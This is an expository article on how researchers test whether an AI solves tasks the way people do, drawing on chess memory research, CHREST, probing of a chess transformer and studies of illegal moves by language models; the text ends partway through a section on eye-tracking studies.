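# Testing whether an AI solves a task the way people do: methods and evidence from chess and beyond

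## What it means to solve a task the way people do

Two systems can give the same answer to a problem but reach it in different ways. Process similarity is the degree to which they reach it through corresponding steps, representations and limits, while output match is agreement in the answers alone. Psychologists have needed this distinction since the middle of the twentieth century, when some of them began to write computer programs as theories of human thinking. The distinction now has practical importance in artificial intelligence (AI), because people who rely on a system want to know whether it will fail where a person would.

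A simple case comes from the first game of Garry Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, on 10 February 1996. Deep Blue advanced a pawn to a square where Kasparov, then world champion, could easily capture it. Kasparov wrote in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he might have offered the same pawn himself if he had been playing White. The sacrifice broke up Black's pawns and opened the board against a somewhat exposed king. He saw no forced way for White to regain the pawn, but he sensed that White probably would. Deep Blue had instead calculated the possible continuations as far as the point, six moves later, where it actually regained the pawn, so its calculation involved no sacrifice.

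Kasparov lost that game and then used the difference to his advantage. Later in the match he slightly changed the order of a well-known opening. He thought a human opponent would have judged the change meaningless. Deep Blue could not usefully compare the new position with similar ones in its database, so it started calculating and found no good plan. Kasparov won the match. He prepared for the rematch a year later on much the same assumptions, which held only for the first game. In the second game, as Kasparov recounted in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, an improved Deep Blue turned down a short-term advantage and showed what he called "a very human sense of danger". He could not tell from the moves alone what had changed inside the machine, and he asked IBM to explain.

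### Three levels of description

The usual vocabulary for such differences comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can analyse any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps by which the system approximates that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to the text-predicting networks behind chatbots.

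One of Marr's own examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total in whatever order the cashier enters the items, and addition has this property, so the computational description of a cash register is arithmetic. This description doesn't specify an algorithm. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn points out that schoolchildren learn one way of adding, while a computer uses binary numbers and special-purpose operations because they are faster. The same algorithm can also be implemented in different ways. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, gives the examples of Python code on a laptop, C++ on a desktop computer and a person sorting index cards by hand.

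Process similarity belongs mainly to the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps a system takes. Brains and chips differ in implementation, but their steps may still correspond. The computational level needs checking too, because two systems that both output chess moves may be solving different problems. A chess engine searches for the strongest move. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and the most likely next move in a game record may not be the best one.

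### Same answers, different procedures

Pylyshyn calls the two kinds of agreement weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs. According to Dawson's textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm and the same architecture, meaning the same set of basic operations for the algorithm to use. Read strictly, the architecture condition would probably rule out strong equivalence between any existing AI system and a person. It is more useful to treat process similarity as a matter of degree and to ask which of the AI's steps and limits correspond to a person's.

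ELIZA, a conversation program of the 1960s, shows how little weak equivalence can mean. It imitated a psychotherapist by matching the user's sentences to templates and returning a suitable phrase. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the program, did not intend it to understand language, but he reported that some users "have been very hard to convince that ELIZA is not human".

The difficulty goes deeper than clever imitation. If one algorithm computes a function, then indefinitely many do, argues the philosopher David Buller in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. He takes an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. An observer guesses that for any input n it works out

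(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

and the guess correctly predicts 727 for an input of 7 and 2528 for an input of 8. Then the programmer explains that the machine really ends with + (2n − n) where the observer wrote + n. Every output stays the same, but the machine passes through different states on the way. Flanagan was content to count both formulas as explanations. Buller objects that they make incompatible claims about the states in between, so they cannot both be true of the machine.

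A more ordinary danger is that a system can pass a finite set of tests while computing a different function, not just the same function in a different way. In the same example, the long product is zero for inputs 1 to 5, so a program that just returned its input would pass the first five tests and fail the sixth, giving 6 instead of 126. Even two procedures that would always agree given unlimited resources can fail on different problems when time or memory runs short.

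### Evidence about the steps in between

Since outputs cannot show which procedure a person used, psychologists look for the procedure's side effects, such as how long it takes. Saul Sternberg's 1966 memory experiment, which Buller describes, is the classic example. Participants saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. They could search the remembered list until they found a match, or search the whole list every time. Both procedures give the same answers, but stopping at a match should produce a quicker "yes" for digits near the front of the list. Sternberg found that responses slowed as the list grew and that the digit's position made no difference, which points to a search of the whole list. The result also counts against choosing between theories by elegance, because people turned out to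 use the procedure that looks wasteful.

The same method works on a pocket calculator. Pylyshyn asks why it takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although it adds both equally fast, and why it is especially quick with the logarithm of 1. The timings are evidence about the algorithm, and the quick answer for 1 suggests a stored result. Errors are evidence too. A last digit that is off by one reflects how the machine stores numbers and what it does when a storage register is full. Human errors can be just as specific. In an experiment that Dawson reports, people who saw letters very briefly mistook E for F more often than F for E, as we would expect if they build up a letter from its strokes and sometimes miss one.

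Human limits on speed and memory can rule out a procedure. Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second. No person can do that, so Kasparov must have used a different procedure when he considered the same pawn move. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973) made this a general method. Each way of doing a task requires a definite use of time and memory, and an experimenter can check both.

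Researchers can also try to record the intermediate states themselves. Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon had a participant talk while solving the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. They drew the person's successive states of knowledge as a graph of 238 points, then wrote a program of 14 rules that, by Dawson's account, reproduced about 80 per cent of the graph. This is far stronger evidence of a shared method than a matching solution, but it comes from one person and a program written to fit that person. With a neural network, researchers can read the internal activations directly, but according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), current methods still fall far short of explaining everything large language models do.

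All of this evidence depends on assumptions. Buller argues that response times can favour one algorithm over another only if a given computational step always corresponds to the same type of brain process. People and machines run on completely different hardware, so comparing their raw times means little, and a better test is whether the same problems are relatively slow for both. A model with many adjustable parts can also fit almost any record after the fact. Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, called this the "degrees of freedom" problem and asked for independent evidence for each part of a model.

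A regular pattern in a system's output may also come from the material it processes rather than from the system itself. Pylyshyn imagines a sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order reverses after one particular signal. A program that reproduced this pattern would be easy to write but would explain almost nothing about the box, which sends English words in Morse code. The double pulse is the letter i, the single pulse is e, and the special signal is c, so the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c." If the box sent German words, the pattern would disappear. AI systems that learn from human text or games raise the same problem, since a humanlike regularity in their output may be a property of what people wrote or played.

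### Humanlike and general are separate questions

Whether a method resembles what people do is a separate question from whether it works the problem through or relies on a heuristic, a quick rule that succeeds in familiar cases. Chess has examples of all four combinations. People often merge the two questions by framing the choice as one between humanlike reasoning and alien heuristics.

| | Works the problem through | Takes a shortcut |
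|---|---|---|
| **Resembles people** | A player carefully calculating variations | A master recognising a familiar pattern |
| **Does not resemble people** | An engine searching every continuation to a set depth | A network choosing whatever move usually came next in its training data |

The records that de Groot (1978) published in *Thought and Choice in Chess* show players calculating carefully. Between 1938 and 1943, he gave players unfamiliar positions from real games and had them think aloud as they looked for a move. Masters also rely on recognition, which Chase and Simon (1973) studied in *Perception in Chess* through chunks, the familiar groups of pieces that a player stores and recalls as units. Recognition is a shortcut, but it is as human as calculation, and so are the mistakes it causes, such as playing the usual move in a position that only looks usual.

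Engine search works differently from either. A chess engine generates the legal moves, the replies to them, and so on. It scores the positions where it has to stop and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Claude Shannon, who laid out the problem of computer chess in 1950, distinguished uniform search, which treats all continuations roughly alike, from selective search, which follows only the promising ones (discussed in Ciancarini and Pareschi's survey *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, 2026). Selective search is closer to human practice in that one respect. No engine can search the whole game, and Kasparov noted that machines of Deep Blue's generation scored the positions where their search stopped mainly by counting material. That count is a heuristic, so even these engines didn't rely on search alone.

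A policy network takes a position and gives a probability to each legal move. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, contains one. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that without search, these probabilities alone determine how it plays. With search, it plays at a superhuman level while evaluating far fewer positions than a brute-force engine, though still many more than a person would. When a network chooses a move without explicit search, the move does not show whether the network used a statistical shortcut or carried out some look-ahead, the working out of future moves, within its layers.

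Ciancarini and Pareschi warn that what looks like chess knowledge in a language model may be a pattern it met in training. For example, a model could continue a common opening correctly because that move usually comes next in game records, then go wrong in a position with no such precedent. Outside chess, Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97 per cent accuracy when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. A person who counts one letter at a time should be about as accurate with 29 letters as with 30.

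But people and machines share some shortcuts. Ku and colleagues also describe a bias in which both people and language models are more likely to accept an argument as valid when its conclusion is believable, even though believability has no bearing on validity. A system with this bias is more humanlike than a flawless logic program but less reliable, so humanlike reasoning isn't necessarily sound.

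### Which people?

Newell observed that the same person can use radically different methods for the same task, depending on goals, background knowledge and small details of the set-up, so there is no single "way people do it". He therefore proposed the rule "Never average over methods". For example, suppose each learner jumps from ignorance to mastery in a single trial, but which trial it is varies between learners. The group's average learning curve will then rise smoothly, and a machine that matched it would not resemble any actual learner.

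Any comparison therefore needs a human-human baseline, the agreement between one person and another on the same measure. Suppose a model picks the same move as a certain master in half of a set of positions. If a second master of equal strength also agrees with the first in half of them, the model matches the first master as well as another master does. If the two masters agree in nine positions out of ten, the model matches the first master much less well than the second does. Comparisons of thinking times, errors or eye movements need the same kind of baseline. They should also consider how much people vary, as well as what they do on average. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite rule-learning studies in which people used heuristics and gave varied answers. Neural networks that had practised on many related tasks captured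 this variety better than purely rule-based models.

Of the differences between people, skill is the one chess measures best. An Elo rating estimates a player's strength from game results. In its standard form, a player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, a win counts 1 and a draw counts a half. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the 1997 rematch, reports that Kasparov's rating had reached 2820 before the match. Friedel (2026) reports in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that chess machines now play at about 3600. By the formula, Kasparov at his 1997 rating would score roughly one point in ninety games against them. This estimate is loose because engines and people mostly earn their ratings against their own kind. Because the rating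 summarises only results, two players with equal ratings may have different strengths and use different methods. Skill also affects the choice of human baseline, and one drawn from masters is unsuitable for a model that plays like a beginner.

### Why chess

Psychologists and computer scientists took up chess separately but kept using it for some of the same reasons. De Groot used it to study how experts think, and Shannon to work out how a machine might choose a move. Ciancarini and Pareschi observe that both were asking how a player represents a position, explores alternatives and settles on one. *Chess as a Behavioral Model* (2013) lists the game's advantages for research on behaviour: moves are discrete and purely cognitive choices, a computer can record and score them, and a position offers about 37 of them on average. McGrath and colleagues add that chess combines intuition with move-by-move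 calculation, and that centuries of theory have supplied human concepts for researchers to look for inside a network. Writers in both fields have compared chess to *Drosophila*, the fruit fly used in much of genetics research.

In 1973, Newell complained that psychology was producing many small experiments whose results were never combined. One remedy he proposed was to study all of a single complex task, so that findings on memory, search and learning would have to fit together. He suggested chess as a candidate, though he conceded that many important mental activities are poorly represented in it. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, which makes it easier to study than most of what people and AI systems do, and a method that looks humanlike in chess may not look so in a conversation or a medical diagnosis. Machines have long played chess well, but strong play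 by itself does not show that they play the way people do. When Ciancarini and Pareschi classified 84 groups of recent chess studies, they did not accept good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead or planning.

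## Chess memory experiments and their use on machines

De Groot first looked for the difference between strong and weak players in how they calculated. When he asked players to think aloud, masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, although they wasted less effort on bad moves. He found a large difference only when he tested their memory.

### Rebuilding a board from memory

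De Groot showed each player a position from an unfamiliar master game, took it away after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked the player to rebuild it on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), a comparison of four theories of chess memory, reports that de Groot's grandmaster put 93 per cent of the pieces on the right squares after 2 to 5 seconds. The weakest player, a strong amateur, managed barely half. Later experiments usually showed the position for five seconds.

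Chase and Simon gave the five-second task to three people: a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each saw five middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, five endgames with 12 to 15, and four boards of randomly placed pieces. After one look at a middle game, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. In the endgames the scores were about eight, seven and four. On the random boards the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Better general memory could not produce that pattern, so the master's advantage had to come from his knowledge of chess.

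This became one of the most cited results in the psychology of expertise, but the experiment tested three people, and each saw four random boards. The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of the 23 or 24 out of 25 that de Groot's masters typically recalled. He complained that some positions looked unreasonable and that others came from the middle of an exchange. When Chase and Simon tried nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, he recalled 81 per cent of the pieces, the amateur 49 per cent and the beginner 33 per cent.

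Chase and Simon explained the advantage through chunks, which are familiar groups of pieces. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but a whole chunk counts as one item. If a master has room for five items and remembers more than twenty pieces, each item must contain four or five pieces on average. A random board has few familiar groups, so the master must remember it almost piece by piece, as a beginner does.

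Chase and Simon added a copying task to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players copied a position onto an empty board beside it and could look back at the original at any time. Chase and Simon assumed that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed one another within two seconds, while a piece placed after a fresh look took about three. They therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as the start of a new chunk.

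They checked this rule against the chess relations between successive pieces: whether one attacked or defended the other, whether they stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or a type. Pieces placed in quick succession shared several of these relations far more often than chance would produce, while pieces separated by a pause shared them at close to the chance rate. The frequencies for quick placements in the two tasks correlated at 0.89, which is good evidence that the pauses mark real divisions between groups of pieces. Much the same relations linked the pieces in the beginner's groups as in the master's, but the master saw larger groups and saw them faster.

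If short-term memory holds a fixed number of chunks, a master should recall larger chunks than a beginner but no more of them. The master's first chunk in a middle game did average more pieces, 3.8 against the beginner's 2.4, but contrary to the prediction he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that he may have linked chunks into larger structures, or filled some gaps by working out where pieces ought to be. The second possibility is a serious concern for any memory test of this kind, because, as De Groot had pointed out, a player could get more than 44 per cent right by setting up the average position from master games.

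### Random boards, mirror images and 50,000 chunks

Simon later described the 1973 work as little more than exploratory. In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon noted that the master in the 1973 study was out of practice. The players had also handled real pieces, and chunks may have seemed smaller because a hand can hold only so many. Gobet and Simon repeated both tasks on a computer. They found the same two-second boundary, but their masters' chunks were substantially larger.

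The finding about random boards also needed correcting, because stronger players do remember them slightly better. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996), Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments that showed players random boards for ten seconds or less. The strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was the 1973 study. Researchers had overlooked the differences because most were too small to be statistically significant in samples of 3 to 40 players. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a real position. Stronger players did not seem to be guessing more, since in the experiments with error counts they put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Gobet and Simon's explanation was that a player who knows more chunks will more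 often find one on a random board by chance.

Simon and a colleague, Kevin Gilmartin, extrapolated from an early computer simulation to estimate that a master knows 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, a range that most later writers shortened to 50,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that 2,500 might be enough. He argued that a chunk might record only the relations between pieces, so the same chunk would serve for White and Black and for any part of the board.

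Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, used mirror images to test whether chunks record exact squares or only the relations between pieces. A reflection keeps every attack and defence but moves the pieces to different squares, so a chunk that recorded only relations would still fit. They showed 25 players normal positions, positions with White's and Black's set-ups exchanged, positions flipped from left to right, and positions with both changes. Exchanging the two sides made little difference. Flipping left and right reduced recall from 77 to 63 per cent for masters, from 50 to 39 for experts and from 35 to 28 for strong amateurs. The average loss was 10.3 percentage points, compared with 11.4 in a simulation in which every chunk recorded exact squares.

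The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma had reached a similar conclusion by dividing boards into quarters. When he swapped two quarters of a position, players recalled the moved pieces badly. When he combined quarters from four different games and left each in its usual place, players recalled the board about as well as a real position, although it made no sense as a game. So recall depends heavily on which squares the pieces occupy, and less than one might expect on understanding the position as a whole.

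These results remove Holding's reason for the lower number, but they do not establish the higher figure of 50,000, which is still an extrapolation from a program. Nobody has counted a master's chunks. Players also recalled the flipped boards far better than random ones, so they may use some knowledge of relations between pieces as well as knowledge of particular squares. Gobet and Simon accepted this possibility.

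Another finding weakened the original theory more. In 1976 Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it, and gave some of them another task during the wait. If the chunks were held in short-term memory, that task should have displaced them. Recall fell by only 6 to 8 per cent, and even a task that involved chess did little harm. Other experimenters showed masters several boards in a row, and most could rebuild four or five with reasonable accuracy. The information must have reached long-term memory within seconds, but the theory assumed that learning a single new chunk takes about eight seconds.

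Gobet and Simon responded with template theory. A template is a chunk that a player has met so often that it has developed slots for the details that vary. Its fixed core might be a dozen pieces typical of a particular opening, and its slots might hold the location of a rook or another small chunk. Building a template may take hours, but filling a slot takes less than a second. A master who recognises the type of position therefore needs to store only the details specific to the one on the board.

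### How CHREST learns and recalls

Template theory also exists as a computer program, CHREST (Chunk Hierarchy and Retrieval Structures). The program makes the theory a process model in a strong sense, because it specifies each step and how long the step takes, so an experiment can show that a particular step is wrong. *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, by Gobet and Waters, describes a version that learned from about 50,000 positions in master games.

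During learning, a simulated eye moves around the board and takes in the pieces within two squares of the point it lands on. The program sorts this group through a discrimination net, a branching structure of tests. Starting at the root, it checks a feature, such as whether a certain piece stands on a certain square, and follows the matching branch to the next test until no further test applies. The node it reaches stores an image of a group of pieces, which the program compares with the board.

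Suppose the eye lands near White's castled king and the node's image contains a king on g1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. If the board has all of these and also a knight on f3, the image is correct but incomplete, and the program adds the knight to it, a step called familiarisation. If the board has a pawn on h3 instead of h2, the image conflicts with the board, and the program grows a new branch and a new node, which is called discrimination. Over thousands of positions, these two steps produce a large collection of chunks, each tied to particular squares. A node becomes a template when it holds at least five elements and more than three of the nodes below it share some piece of information, such as a square or a type of piece. The program then turns that information into a slot.

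In the recall test, CHREST sees a new board for five simulated seconds. Its simulated eye moves around the board, and the program sorts what it finds through the finished net. Each time it recognises a chunk or template, it puts a pointer to it into a short-term memory that holds three. It can fill a template slot in 250 milliseconds and add a detail to a known chunk in two seconds, but it cannot create a new chunk, because that takes more than five seconds. It then reconstructs the position from the recognised chunks and filled slots.

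Gobet and Waters compared the program with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. They grew nets of different sizes and chose the four that best matched four groups of players on ordinary positions. Without changing any other setting, they tested the same nets on boards with varying amounts of disorder. Across all conditions, the program's scores accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the human averages.

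The program was badly wrong about boards where a third of the pieces had been randomised. The net matched to the grandmasters recalled 53 per cent of the pieces on these boards, while the real grandmasters recalled 28 per cent. The program could still find templates and fill their slots, but the grandmasters apparently could not, or did not try. Some players said they had concentrated on one small area of the disordered boards. When Gobet and Waters restricted the program's simulated eye to two rows, its scores moved closer to the human ones. But they added this restriction after the fact, without a record of which players had used the strategy, and nobody has tested it independently.

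Another problem is that the program needed 300,009 chunks to match the grandmasters, three times the upper end of the earlier range. It needed 1,010 to match the weakest club players. Either grandmasters know far more patterns than Simon and Gilmartin supposed, or the program uses its patterns less efficiently than people do, and the fit to the recall scores doesn't show which.

### Three rival accounts

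Holding thought that chunks were the wrong explanation altogether. In his SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge), masters play better because they search more effectively, judge the resulting positions better and know more. He proposed that they remember a position by its gist, as a set of familiar themes or a variation on a standard type, and store much of this in words. He also argued that the chunks in the 1973 study were too small to suggest good moves and that recognising a position could not replace looking ahead.

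Part of this criticism was fair, and Gobet and Simon conceded that the early estimates of chunk size were too low. On look-ahead, they replied that Chase and Simon had never limited recognition to the position on the board. A player who imagines a move can also recognise patterns in the resulting position, and these suggest the next move to consider. Gobet's objections to SEEK's account of memory are stronger. Masters recall about 70 per cent of a position after seeing it for one second, which leaves little time for a verbal summary. A visual and spatial task during the exposure cut recall by more than two thirds, but a verbal task hardly affected it. Random boards have no gist, so SEEK does not clearly explain why strong players still recall them slightly better than weaker players do.

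Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed that experts develop a way of storing information directly in long-term memory. For chess, they described a retrieval structure that corresponds to the 64 squares and lets a strong player quickly store the locations of individual pieces. Their best evidence came from one player who had memorised a game without seeing a board. When asked what stood on a given square, he answered in about two seconds and was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

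If masters had such a structure for single pieces, they should be able to fill it from a random board, but even after a full minute they placed only about 17 of 26 random pieces correctly. Gobet allows that the theory also has a looser reading, in which experts attach whole patterns to the structure instead of single pieces. This version fits the results better, but it explains them mostly by pattern recognition, so it differs little from template theory. Gobet helped build template theory, so he is not a neutral judge of its competitors. His complaint that SEEK and the retrieval structure are too vague to simulate is easier to accept, because readers can check it against what the proponents of each theory specified.

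Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang proposed the third rival account. They argued that the size of an expert's advantage depends on how much goal-relevant structure the material contains and on whether the expert attends to it. Real positions have a lot of this structure, from the rules of movement up to strategic plans, while random boards have little. The account relates what people see to what they recall without describing the steps in between, so in Marr's terms it is closer to the computational level than to the algorithmic one.

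Vicente and Wang noticed that the usual random boards are only partly random. Experimenters move the pieces from a master game to random squares, so each side still has one king and usually at most one queen, and an expert could exploit that. They predicted that experts would lose their advantage if the pieces were also chosen at random. Gobet and Waters built such boards, one of which had three black knights and three white bishops. CHREST predicted that recall would rise by 6.1 percentage points for every 100 points on the British rating scale, which is roughly the gap between an average club player and a grandmaster. The observed rise was 5.2 percentage points, after an adjustment for age and general visual memory.

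This is weak evidence against Vicente and Wang's account. The unadjusted averages were 12.0 per cent for the weakest group, 16.3 for the masters and 14.8 for the grandmasters, a difference of about one piece in 25 between the best and worst groups. Their account also correctly predicted that stronger players' advantage would shrink as the boards became more disordered, so an account can predict most of the human pattern without specifying a mechanism.

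### Unfamiliar positions as a test for AI

The recall task is informative about people because they have only five seconds, a narrow field of sharp vision and a small short-term memory. A neural network receives the whole board at once, as a grid of numbers or a line of text, and the position stays available while it computes, so perfect reproduction would show only that the network had received the input. Researchers can still compare familiar and disrupted positions, using a measure other than recall.

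Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start but otherwise keeps the rules of chess. Memorised openings are useless in it, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. They studied a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million parameters. It plays ordinary chess at about 2750 Elo without explicit search, but they report that it drops closer to amateur level in Chess960.

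Their own experiment measured the network's internal activations rather than its play. They used probes, simple classifiers that detect from these activations whether a position shows a given concept. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary positions, then tested them on both ordinary positions and 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had annotated, 40 for each of six concepts. For knight outposts, squares where a knight is hard to drive away, the best probe's accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent on ordinary positions to 72.4 per cent on Chess960 positions. For control of the centre, one method's accuracy fell only from 70.6 to 69.2 per cent.

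Lomasov and colleagues summarise the loss as 10 to 20 per cent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. In their detailed results, however, the drops average only 7.6 percentage points, ranging from 1.5 to 11.7 across the six concepts and three probing methods. The network could also still represent the concepts in a slightly different form that the probes missed because they were trained only on ordinary positions. Probes trained and tested on Chess960 alone often did no better, and sometimes worse, but this may be because the network handles these positions poorly or because 240 training examples are too few. The study does not compare the network with people on the same positions.

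In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested the moves that language models choose. They added newer models after the original January study. They prepared three sets of 500 positions. The first contained opening positions that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the second, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and kept only the positions absent from the database. For the third, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The table gives the share of answers that broke the rules of chess.

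| Model and setting | Common openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT-5 figures use moves written as a start and a target square, while the others use standard chess notation, so small differences between models mean little. The rise from left to right appears in every row. Move quality also fell. The researchers used a strong engine to score how much each move worsened the position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as 1,000. Gemini's average loss was 14 in the openings, 207 after random moves and 729 on the randomly placed boards. The models date from 2025 and early 2026 and mostly ran at their lowest reasoning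 settings. Newer ones may do better.

The three sets differ in more than familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54 per cent of the randomly placed positions, compared with 0.4 per cent of the openings. A check rules out most moves, and positions with a check produced between 57 and 97 per cent of the illegal answers on the randomly placed boards, depending on the model. The illegal share still rose when positions with a check were excluded. For GPT-4o, an older model, it went from 33 per cent after random moves to 52 per cent on random placements. Some of Claude's failures came from a length limit, which cut off 200 of its 500 answers on the randomly placed boards. Of its remaining answers there, 54 per cent were illegal.

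Move quality is harder to interpret than legality because the sets may also differ in difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised engine that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, made no illegal moves in any set, but its average loss ranged from 0.04 to 0.54 pawns between sets. Pleiss and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty on move quality. They rely more on the illegal moves, since the rules are the same on every board.

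### What a drop can and cannot show

Both studies treat a drop on unfamiliar positions as a sign that a system depends on learned patterns. That inference is reasonable when alternative explanations are controlled for, but it doesn't show that the system is unlike a person. The master in the 1973 study recalled 16 pieces from real middle games and about two from random boards, and nobody concluded that he didn't understand chess. Dependence on familiar patterns is one of the best-established facts about human experts.

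The drop also does not show that a system resembles a person. Any learner that has picked up regularities from ordinary games will do worse when they disappear, however it represents what it has learned. CHREST shows the effect using chunks tied to squares, and Vicente and Wang could predict most of it without proposing any form of representation. A transformer might show it because it has learned groups of pieces as a master does, or because it has learned which strings of characters tend to occur together in written positions. Pleiss and colleagues raise something close to the second possibility, that an odd position may break up into text fragments that were rare in the model's training data.

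A more telling test would compare how much each kind of disruption harms people and networks. In people, exchanging the two sides barely reduces recall, a left-right flip reduces it by about ten points, assembling a board from quarters of four games reduces it a little, and random placement reduces it most. Researchers could give a network the same kinds of board and see whether the quality of its moves falls in the same order. They would need people to choose moves on those boards as well, since the human figures are for recall. They would also have to check how the network receives its input, because if the input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, exchanging the two sides will have no effect by design, and a match with people on that condition would not be evidence of similarity.

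There is some evidence of how people perform when familiar patterns are disrupted. Holding and Robert Reynolds gave semi-random positions to players of widely different strength. Stronger players remembered the positions no better than weaker ones but were still better at searching for the best move. Holding took this as evidence against chunking. Gobet and Simon replied that the memory test covered only the starting position, while recognition could still help with the positions players imagined during their search. On either interpretation, strong players kept their advantage in choosing moves after losing it in memory. People also seem to apply the rules accurately when the pieces look unfamiliar. In an experiment that Pleiss and colleagues cite, experts and novices had to detect checks on boards that used either the usual piece symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed them down,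 but both groups made errors less than 1 per cent of the time.

The language models with minimal reasoning look different from people, because they stopped following the rules reliably when the familiar patterns were gone. But GPT-5's illegal moves on the random boards fell from 65 to 12.4 per cent when it could reason at moderate length, and it wrote about five times as much text on those boards as on the openings. Some of the apparent difference from people may therefore reflect how much reasoning the test allowed. Pleiss and colleagues list a human baseline on randomised positions as future work. Without one, nobody knows how often a club player would overlook a check on the same boards, or how much longer the player would need to avoid it.

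## Eye movements, spoken thoughts and thinking time

The memory experiments measured what a player remembers after seeing a board for a few seconds. Choosing a move takes longer, and most of the thinking behind it can't be inferred from the move alone. Psychologists have tried to study this thinking with process measures, which record how a person reached an answer: where players look, what they say as they think, and how long they take. AI systems have rough counterparts to each of these measures. When an AI's results match those of human players, the AI and the players may be taking similar steps, or they may only find the same problems hard.

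### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker estimates the direction of a person's gaze, and in some of the chess studies it does this a thousand times a second. Software divides the record into fixations, during which the eyes stay almost still, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. People need these jumps because only the fovea, a small region of the retina, gives sharp vision (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*). The visual system suppresses new information during a saccade, so researchers usually treat fixations as the periods when a viewer takes in information.

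Researchers can't safely infer a person's thoughts from this record, because people may not be thinking about what they are looking at, and may look elsewhere before they have finished with it. Hessels and colleagues describe an experiment by Hooge and Erkelens in which people searched for a circle among letter Cs. In 5 to 55 per cent of trials, people looked at the circle, moved on to another item and then came back, so their eyes had apparently left before they had worked out what they were seeing. People also use their peripheral vision. Blocking it disrupts figure skating and slalom skiing more than blocking central vision does.

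In chess, a fixation shows roughly which part of the board a player is taking in, but not which move they are considering, or whether they are considering one at all.

### Where strong players look first

Reingold and colleagues (2001), in *Visual span in expert chess players*, measured how large an area around the point of fixation a player can use. Experts had much larger spans than weaker players on real positions but not on random ones, the same pattern as in the recall experiments. According to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2024), Reingold's study compared 8 experts with 8 intermediate players and 16 novices. The experts made fewer fixations, and a larger share of their fixations fell between pieces instead of on them. A player who looks at an empty square between a rook and a king may be taking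 in both, as one would expect of someone who sees the board in chunks.

A related experiment shows that experts process some chess relations involuntarily. Players had to judge whether a marked piece was checking the king. Unmarked pieces interfered with the experts' responses but not with the novices'. Gaze records would not reveal this, because the experts did not need to look at each piece in turn.

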